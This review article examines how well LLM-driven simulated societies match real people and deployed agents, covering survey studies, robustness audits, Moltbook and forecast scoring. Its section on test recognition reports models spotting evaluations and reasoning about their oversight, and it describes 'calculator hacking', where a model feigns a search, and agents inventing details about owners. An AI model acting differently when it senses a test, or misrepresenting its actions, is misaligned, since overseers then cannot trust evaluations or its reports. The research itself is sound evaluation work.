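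The two studies used different models, questions and kinds of personal information, so it is hard to say why their results look so different. A better model probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and did no better. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would help little in predicting answers about exercise. Their interview may have been closer in topic to the General Social Survey than the 500 questions were to the 19 new studies.

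### Predicting real comments

Generative agents mostly write, and answers on a scale don't capture that. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict a real person's written reply to a post or news article. They used political posts on X in English and German, and Luxembourgish comments on a news site.

For each of 650 test users per language, they gave the model up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a short biography that another model had inferred from them, or both. The model then wrote the user's next reply. The researchers compared it with the real one, partly by a distance in meaning that runs from 0 (the same) to 2. They tested three small open models before and after fine-tuning, which here meant extra training on replies by 3,800 other users. The results for Llama 3.1, with both kinds of information,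 show what fine-tuning changed:

| Language | Length compared with the real reply | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.420 → 0.397 |
| German | 1.21 → 0.92 | 0.509 → 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 1.29 → 0.90 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

Fine-tuning brought the replies closer to the right length in all three languages. It brought them clearly closer in meaning to real comments only in English, and in Luxembourgish it moved them further away. A reader who judged the Luxembourgish replies by how much they looked like real comments might well have preferred the fine-tuned ones, even though they were further off in meaning.

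One of their English examples shows how a believable reply can still be wrong. Someone complains about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user answers, "Story of my life." The model replied that this was annoying before fine-tuning, but afterward it told the person to be grateful to have a job. People do write such things online, but this user had expressed the opposite feeling.

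Schwager and colleagues found that a user's earlier replies were a better guide than a biography, and that the biography became redundant after fine-tuning. This is a problem for the many simulations that describe each agent in a paragraph. The test includes only posts that the user answered, so it doesn't measure whether agents stay silent when real users would, as they must in a simulated social network.

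### Matching a population

An opinion pollster only needs to know how many villagers will come to the party, not which ones. Errors about individuals may cancel out, so agents that predict individuals poorly could still give a good estimate for the whole village.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' errors often didn't cancel out. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes, typically by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers estimate that asking ten randomly chosen people would produce about as much error. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were more trusting than people's, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and better informed.

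The 1,000-person study measured eight such distortions, including biased averages, too little variation and exaggerated effects in experiments. Combining interviews and survey answers closed about half of the typical gap between the demographic agents and the real participants. Some groups are harder to simulate than others. In the 2024 version, accuracy differed between the best- and worst-predicted political groups by about 12 percentage points when the model had only demographic facts and about 8 when it had interviews.

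A simulation's accuracy score depends on who takes part in the test. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education. In the 1,000-person study, only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. If that study's agents are also less accurate for people with less education, its accuracy figures are slightly too high for the country as a whole.

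### Known experiments and training data

An experiment changes one thing and measures the difference, so it is closer to the what-if questions people want simulations to answer. Published experiments are easy to rerun with agents in place of people. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

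The problem is leakage, in which information about the right answers gets into a model's training data. The PIMMUR audit found that models can often identify the experiment they are in.

Peng and colleagues found signs of leakage when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment, but none in a new design. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the pattern is not proof of leakage because the two designs may have differed in other ways. Researchers who used only the classic experiment would have counted the twins' result as a success.

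Researchers can reduce the risk that a model has already seen the results by using experiments whose results came out after its training data ended. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a sample of Americans in each condition and took the difference between conditions as its prediction. Many of the experiments were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended.

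*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers nearly the same set of experiments and reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can predict how people will respond to something new.

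However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, so a simulator that doubled every effect would still score a perfect 1. That is acceptable for choosing the best of five campaign messages, but not for deciding whether the best one is worth its cost. The experiments were also limited to surveys, in which participants read something and answered questions without interacting with each other.

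A test of this kind also becomes unreliable once its results are published, because they can end up in the training data of the next generation of models. Testing those models requires new experiments. Knowledge of similar studies is harder to exclude, but using it may be legitimate. Human forecasters rely on it too, and it does no harm if the simulator will only have to predict more studies of the same kind.

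### Replicate first, then predict

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, propose a two-stage method. Researchers start with a simple agent and add components until it reproduces known findings. They then keep the agent fixed, change the situation, and record what it predicts.

Their first case was an experiment on third-party punishment. A player sees someone refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to have that person fined $6. In the human study, punishers later won more trust from others and were more trustworthy. The simplest agents, running on GPT-4o, punished every time, which left no non-punishers for comparison. When the researchers gave the agents different personalities, some did not punish, but the agents still trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. The researchers then prompted the agents to reflect on what the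 other player was thinking and had done. These agents sent 22% more money to punishers than to non-punishers. People had also sent punishers more.

The second case was a group game in which players could contribute to a shared fund, gossip about one another and, in one version, vote to exclude someone. Cross and colleagues wanted to reproduce six patterns from the human study. The agent that had worked in the first case reproduced only three. Adding a prompt to think strategically about long-term earnings raised the total to five, but a prompt about emotions didn't help.

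The three out of six is the most informative number because the researchers had not yet adjusted the agent to the second experiment. They got five out of six after trying several designs and keeping the best. If each of five designs had an independent 10% chance of matching a pattern by luck, the chance that at least one would match it is 41%. Cross and colleagues checked that the final agent still reproduced the findings about punishment, and they acknowledge that their hand-written prompts gave them a good deal of freedom.

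In the second stage, they predicted that fewer players would punish if nobody could find out. In the simulation, 64.8% punished in public and 48.9% in private. They also predicted that a discussion before each round of the group game would raise contributions by about 7%. They have not yet tested either prediction on people. Testing the first would take only about 150 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, but it would be a rather weak test of the agents. The direction of the difference would tell us less than its size, because earlier research had already found that people behave better when others are watching, and GPT-4o may have learned this from its training data.

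### From individuals to groups

Cross and colleagues' second case also shows why good individual agents aren't enough. Agents that behaved realistically in pairs still got half of the group patterns wrong. In the basic group game, real players contribute less over the rounds because they see others getting away with giving little. The simulated players reduced their contributions only once they had the extra prompt.

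Unrealistic agents can also produce a realistic group pattern, so Sen and colleagues recommend checking the agents separately from the outcome. Their invented example is a simulation of an online forum for vegans, built to test whether a new moderation rule would make conversations less hostile. Researchers could first give the agents a survey about veganism to see whether they roughly share forum members' views. The survey wouldn't show whether the agents argue like members, but if their views didn't match, researchers would have reason to distrust the simulation even if its level of hostility was realistic.

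In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) examined whether chatbots show homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. They studied the first 28 days of Chirper.ai, a social network whose 33,299 members were all chatbots, mostly running on GPT-3.5. Human users wrote the chatbots' biographies and could then only watch.

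The chatbots formed communities that closely followed the language in which they posted. Among the English-speaking chatbots, pairs that interacted more also posted more similar content, but the correlations were only between 0.013 and 0.024. Similarity therefore accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in how much two chatbots interacted.

Nobody had told the chatbots to seek out similar chatbots, and He and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the tendency from human language. But the site's design could also explain it. Each chatbot chose from a feed of 20 posts, drawn partly from its own searches and from accounts it already followed. A chatbot that searched in Japanese would mostly have found posts in Japanese. The researchers could test this explanation by having a program pick posts at random from the same feeds. If the communities still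 formed, the feed would be enough to explain them.

The study also had no human network for comparison. People do show homophily, but the researchers didn't check whether people show it to the same degree as the agents or for the same reasons. Larooij and Törnberg describe a more demanding approach by Mou and colleagues, who simulated how attitudes change on Twitter. Mou and colleagues measured how far the average simulated attitude was from the real one, how much attitudes varied, and how closely simulated and real attitudes followed the same course over time.

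### Robustness audits

A match with human data could also be an accident of how the researchers wrote the prompts. To check for this, researchers can run a robustness audit, in which they vary choices that shouldn't matter and report which conclusions still hold. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why these audits are necessary.

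They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Every agent had the same personality, a strategic player out to maximise its own payoff. The researchers changed only the layout of the description, from a paragraph of prose to a bulleted list, and ran each version 30 times. On GPT-5.2, the agents with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The size of the gap depended on the model:

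| Model | Gap in cooperation between the two layouts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

A team that audited only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. Sensitivity to layout also weakens any claim that a simulation matches people. If layout alone can move cooperation by 76 points, a researcher who tries enough layouts will probably find one that agrees with almost any human result.

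Other results were more stable. Changing how the agents' memory presented earlier rounds made little difference. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation talked on a social network. Ye and colleagues found that at least 69% of interactions were between agents on the same side, whichever side had the best-connected members. But the share was only 46% in a network where like-minded agents started out slightly less connected to each other, compared with 54% in the other two networks. So the simulation supports the claim that echo chambers form in some networks, but not the claim that they form in all networks.

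Ye and colleagues treat sensitivity to the social network differently from sensitivity to prompt layout. Who is connected to whom is part of the social situation, so if a result depends on it, researchers should limit their claim to the networks where it holds. Prompt layout has no counterpart in the real world, so a result that depends on it may have nothing to do with people.

An audit of Rosa's party might test the claim that more than half the town hears the news within two days. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as support, say, a majority hearing in at least 90% of runs. They might combine three wordings of the character descriptions, three language models and two designs for the agents' memory to make 18 versions. They would run each version 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the program's chance choices, for a total of 360 runs. A useful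 finding might be that the claim held in 12 versions and failed in all six that used one particular model.

Critics could object that such an audit is expensive, and that all research methods are sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields routinely check for their own sensitivities, and that the size of an audit should depend on the claim. A light check is enough for somebody looking for ideas, but somebody advising a government needs a thorough one. They also suggest that researchers list what they did not vary, so that others can test it.

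An audit doesn't replace human data, because it can't expose a bias that all the models share.

### When no reference data exist

People often want to simulate something because nobody has tried it. If a government is considering a new kind of tax, there are no records of how its citizens responded to it.

Researchers can still test the simulator on changes that have already happened. Suppose they want to know how many guests would come if Rosa moved her party to Sunday, and they have records of ten other towns that moved a similar event. They can simulate each town without giving the model the outcome, then compare the predictions with the records. The model must not have read about these events either, so obscure or recent ones are best. If the predictions are typically off by two guests, researchers can expect a similar error for Rosa's town. These results are much weaker evidence about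 a different kind of change, such as charging for entry.

Another approach is to change the inputs and see whether the model responds sensibly. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of 125 countries, included three checks for memorisation and tested how predictions changed when the researchers altered the information about a country. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* describes a test that uses factors the researchers invented, so they can't be in any training data. In one example, a person has a dinosaur companion, and the model reads fabricated research on whether this makes people happier. The test can expose a model that merely follows the wording of what it has read, but it can't show whether the model is right about people, because there are no real cases to compare it with.

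Intuition is not a reliable check in these cases. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both humans and twins. The group's predictions matched the actual effect, within their margin of error, in all five experiments for humans but in only two for twins. People who can't anticipate how a simulation will behave are unlikely to know when to discount its results.

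For an important decision, the most direct solution is to create reference data. A government could publish the simulation's predictions for a few districts, then try the new tax there. It would then know how large the errors were before applying the tax everywhere, although a small trial can miss effects that appear only when everyone is involved.

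## Do simulated societies predict what deployed AI agents do?

A simulation meant to predict deployed agents can run the very model that a company is about to release, so resemblance to humans no longer matters. But the same model can behave differently in a different setting. Compare a simulated town with an assistant that manages an office worker's calendar:

| | Simulated town | Calendar assistant |
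|---|---|---|
| Persona | An invented resident with a job and friends | An assistant to a real employee |
| Tools | Actions the researchers built, such as walking or baking | Real calendars and email |
| Incentives | Goals or penalties written into the town | Instructions from the employer and the user |
| Memory | Often a record of everything the agent has perceived | Whatever the product keeps between sessions |
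| Signs of a test | A small, closed world with unusual rules | Ordinary requests from real users |

Agents in Emergence World died if they ran out of energy, a pressure that a calendar assistant doesn't face. Deployed agents are also supervised more closely. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 68% of the deployed agents they studied took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Companies have since given agents longer tasks, but deployed agents still rarely run unsupervised for two weeks, as the agents in the simulated town did.

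### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will make any forecast too reassuring. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. The researchers gave a separate copy of the model full records of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

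A model may recognise a test only when asked, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it was being overseen. They found such signs in 62% to 76% of records from alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as its developers intend, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

The study didn't include simulated towns. A model placed in a town with ten residents and a tool for arson probably has plenty of clues that the town is simulated, but researchers would need to measure this.

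### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program with a "heartbeat" that woke each agent on a schedule to fetch Moltbook's instructions, read the feed and sometimes post. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

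If the agents did all this unprompted, it is the kind of surprise a simulated society should help predict. But an owner could tell an agent what to post at any time, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' using the posting times of 55,932 accounts over 14 days.

Li reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat would post at regular intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular ones. The measure is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

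*CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap*

If an agent's gaps are 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours, its coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.2. If they are 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 42 minutes and 15 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the CoV is above 1.5.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of classifiable accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Leaning autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
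| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Only accounts with at least five posts could be classified, and these were 17.6% of the total. The 15.3% is therefore 1,510 accounts, or 2.7% of all accounts that posted or commented in the data. The timing of most of the others is unknown.

Li then looked for the first appearance of six viral phenomena and compared how common each was before and after a shutdown of the site.

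| Phenomenon | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably started by people |
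| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The platform's own instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, which explains the fifth row well. The other origins are less certain. Li found each one by searching for keywords, and those for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may be unrelated to the posts that became famous. An account's overall timing also can't show whether a person prompted a particular post.

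Li adds that the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding post looks like human work, but this is a judgement of style, and people in Turing tests often get such judgements wrong.

### What the shutdown can confirm

Li's main check of the method uses the shutdown that followed the discovery of the security flaw. When Moltbook came back, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents with people actively behind them returned first, as the method would predict.

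This check has several problems. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that Li gives elsewhere for all classifiable accounts. Li also writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did, and counts this as support too. The length of the shutdown is also unclear. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the same paper are about 68 hours apart, and *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) found a 41.7-hour gap in the posting record.

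Since every agent needed a person to reconnect it, an early return may only show that its owner was paying attention. The shutdown could also have distorted the CoV. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for 14 days, except during the 44-hour shutdown. That gap would raise its CoV from 0 to about 1.02, enough to class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown.

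Agents can also post irregularly without human help. An agent that woke on schedule and had a one-in-ten chance of posting each time would have a CoV of about 0.95. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) also found that Moltbook changed its heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, midway through Li's study.

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, often because they acted in bursts too fast for anyone to type. Their measure counted comments, while Li's counted only posts. But a person can also write a script that posts in bursts, so an account can be both automated and directed by a person. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day. When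 two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

Other evidence points to human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. That could mean owners were prompting their agents, or only that their computers were switched on.

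Li acknowledges having no sample of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, which a proper check of the method would need. The study gives good reason not to treat the viral posts as spontaneous behaviour, but its percentages are rough at best.

### What the interactions amounted to

Zerhoudi and colleagues asked whether Moltbook worked as a social network, regardless of who wrote the posts. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 91.4% of the threads with comments, the author of the post never commented, and in 85.6%, no comment received a reply. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% for similar measures on human platforms.

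The site limited access to deep threads, so the researchers probably missed some replies. But *Fast Response or Silence* found a similar pattern. About 9.4% of comments got a reply within five minutes, and only slightly more, 9.8%, got one within an hour.

The agents' profiles were a poor guide to their behavior, since 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. The travel community contained no posts about travel.

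Moltbook's instructions had more influence. The site changed them several times, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after. When the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions fell by 88%. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist that agents ran at each heartbeat. These comparisons aren't controlled experiments, because other things changed at the same time, but the immediate 88% drop is hard to explain without the cap.

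Another study, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found more social behaviour, although it also reports low reciprocity, at 2.9%, and a weak link between profiles and posts. When automated token-trading posts flooded the site, 305 of the 886 posts discussing the flood in unrelated communities were complaints. Agents also tended to post more after their most popular post, although an agent whose most popular post happened to come early would show the same pattern.

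The studies' counts of agent posts conflict. Li describes 226,938 posts up to 10 February as the complete public record, but Feng and colleagues count 356,389 token-trading posts on 9 February alone.

### Moltbook and the simulated towns

In Smallville, most pairs of agents knew of each other after two days. Extrapolating from this to a live network would have greatly overestimated the number of lasting ties on Moltbook.

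However, this comparison was made after the fact. Park and colleagues never forecast what agents would do on a public forum, so Moltbook can't prove them wrong. Smallville and Moltbook also differ in almost every way that matters for such a forecast. Smallville was tiny, and its agents had memories and plans. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory between sessions and no real goals. Moltbook's agents also ran on newer models.

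Memory may explain part of the difference. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that Moltbook's agents barely adapted to one another, and they attribute the site's failure to develop a stable structure to its lack of a shared social memory. Supplying a memory may not be enough. Smallville's program searched its agents' memories for them, whereas agents in the AI Village, a live project described in Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, can search their shared history but seldom do, so they keep rediscovering the same lessons.

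In the simulations, researchers gave Isabella the idea for her party and told Project Sid's priests to spread their religion, and people probably started Crustafarianism on the live network. In all three cases, the agents mainly passed the idea on, so a forecaster would also have to predict what people will ask agents to do.

### Forecasts checked against real use

No published study appears to have recorded a simulated society's forecast in advance and then scored it against what deployed agents did. The closest work forecasts a single model's replies.

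Williams and colleagues began with real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model. They removed everything after a user's message, had a new, unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After the new model's release, they counted the same misbehaviors in its real conversations. Starting from real messages removed most of the clues that let models recognize other tests. On all three measures of test awareness, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

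The researchers fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Across this model and two earlier ones, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that could come from some problems being consistently more common than others. A harder test compared the simulation with a forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average.

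The simulation was more useful when rates changed. It came closer than the simple forecast on eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer would not know in advance which rates would change this much, but a forecast is most valuable for those that do.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

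Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers used another model to generate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model a real record and a simulated one and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records. This tests whether the environment is believable. Passing makes the tested model less likely to notice the simulation, but researchers still have to compare the predicted rates with the real ones.

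Some companies use simulations without expecting them to predict accurately how often an outcome will occur. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tries out customer-service agents on simulated customers before testing them on real ones. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes and has exposed faults such as failed tool calls. As with design prototypes, developers can fix a fault after seeing it once. Nubank still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

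### A village with 239 personal agents

In June 2026, residents of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in California, received personal AI agents that could search the calendar, sign them up for events and negotiate introductions with other residents' agents. In a plan published beforehand, Edge Esmeralda (2026) argued that simulations are a poor way to learn whether agents tied to real people develop trust or collude, because those people have to live with the consequences.

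The plan also listed predictions, "so we can be wrong in public". The organisers expected residents with active agents to make more new acquaintances than those with inactive ones, and people to hand over scheduling faster than relationships. They based these predictions on judgement, not a simulation, and gave no probabilities.

The organisers' later report, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, doesn't score the predictions. It counts 239 agents, which identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to residents. Both people accepted and began to chat in 147 cases, about a quarter of those suggested. These figures can't settle the first prediction because the report doesn't compare residents whose agents were active with those whose agents were inactive. The second prediction fits the report's account that people initially used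 their agents mainly for practical questions.

The report does describe problems that researchers might have looked for in a simulation. Agents invented personal details about their owners, and together they used up a shared supply of credits. Testing agents one at a time could have caught the first problem, but the second arises only when many agents draw on the same supply.

Agents also moved much faster than people. Successful negotiations between agents took a median of 4.9 seconds, while the median time from discovering a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours. A simulation would therefore need to model both the residents and the agents accurately to forecast how many introductions would succeed.

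### How to score a simulated society

Suppose a company is about to give every employee in ten offices an agent that arranges meetings with colleagues' agents, and it wants to know which offices will have trouble with double-booking. A fair test would go as follows.

1. **Record the forecasts first.** The researchers simulate each office 100 times. If an employee gets double-booked in 80 runs for one office, the forecast for that office is 80%. They publish all ten forecasts, with the model version and the dates they cover, before the agents go live.
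2. **Match the setup.** The simulated agents have the same model, instructions, tools, memory and number of colleagues as the real ones. The researchers replace only what would be unsafe to use, such as live email, and check for signs of test awareness in both settings.
3. **Define events that logs can count.** "An employee has two accepted meetings at the same time during the first week" is countable, while "the agents cooperate badly" isn't. Identities need care too. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) reports that two apparently different agents on the California village's forum were posting from one account.
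4. **Choose a simple baseline.** If an earlier version of the agents caused double-booking in 30% of offices, the baseline forecast is 30% for every office.
5. **Score both sets of forecasts.** The researchers wait for the week to end and apply the same scoring rule to the simulation and the baseline.

A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

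*Brier score = average of (p − o)²*

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose the simulation gave four offices an 80% chance of double-booking and the other six a 20% chance. Double-booking then happened in three of the four and one of the six.

| Forecast | Offices | Outcome | Squared error each | Total |
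|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | Happened | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1 | Didn't happen | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1 | Happened | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 5 | Didn't happen | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total is 1.60, so the simulation's Brier score is 0.16. For the baseline, the four offices with double-booking contribute 0.49 each and the other six contribute 0.09 each, for a total of 2.50 and a score of 0.25. The simulation's error is therefore 36% lower than the baseline's.

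Ten offices are too few to be confident in this result, though. If one of the three correctly predicted offices had not double-booked, the simulation would have scored 0.22 and the baseline 0.21. Predictions about a large network such as Moltbook are even harder to test, because there is only one Moltbook. Researchers would need many separate forecasts about it, and the errors in those forecasts might all have the same cause.

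A forecast can also change what happens. If the company sees the 80% forecast and fixes the agents, the researchers have to rerun the simulation with the fix and record new forecasts.

### Rare events and changing models

The Brier score works poorly for rare events. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. If the researchers had scored each reply separately, this 21-fold error would have made the expected Brier score only about 0.03% worse than that of a perfect forecast of the rate. The expected logarithmic score would have been about 23% worse, because it heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that happens. Williams and colleagues used a score of this kind.

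No scoring rule helps if the event never appears in the simulation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The problem is worse for simulated societies because each run produces a single outcome. If none of 20 simulated towns has a fire, the true chance of a fire could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Researchers can deliberately simulate the situations most likely to cause trouble and then correct for that choice, but they have to know which situations those are.

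Deployed systems also keep changing. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Researchers should therefore state which versions and instructions a forecast assumes, and report its accuracy separately before and after any change.

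Changes to a live network can also provide new tests of a simulation. When Moltbook sped up its heartbeat, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%, because agents wrote far more posts than they commented on. A good simulation should have predicted at least the direction of that change. Researchers could still run this test on Moltbook's old records, using models trained before February 2026. For the next such change on a live network, they could record the forecast before it happens.
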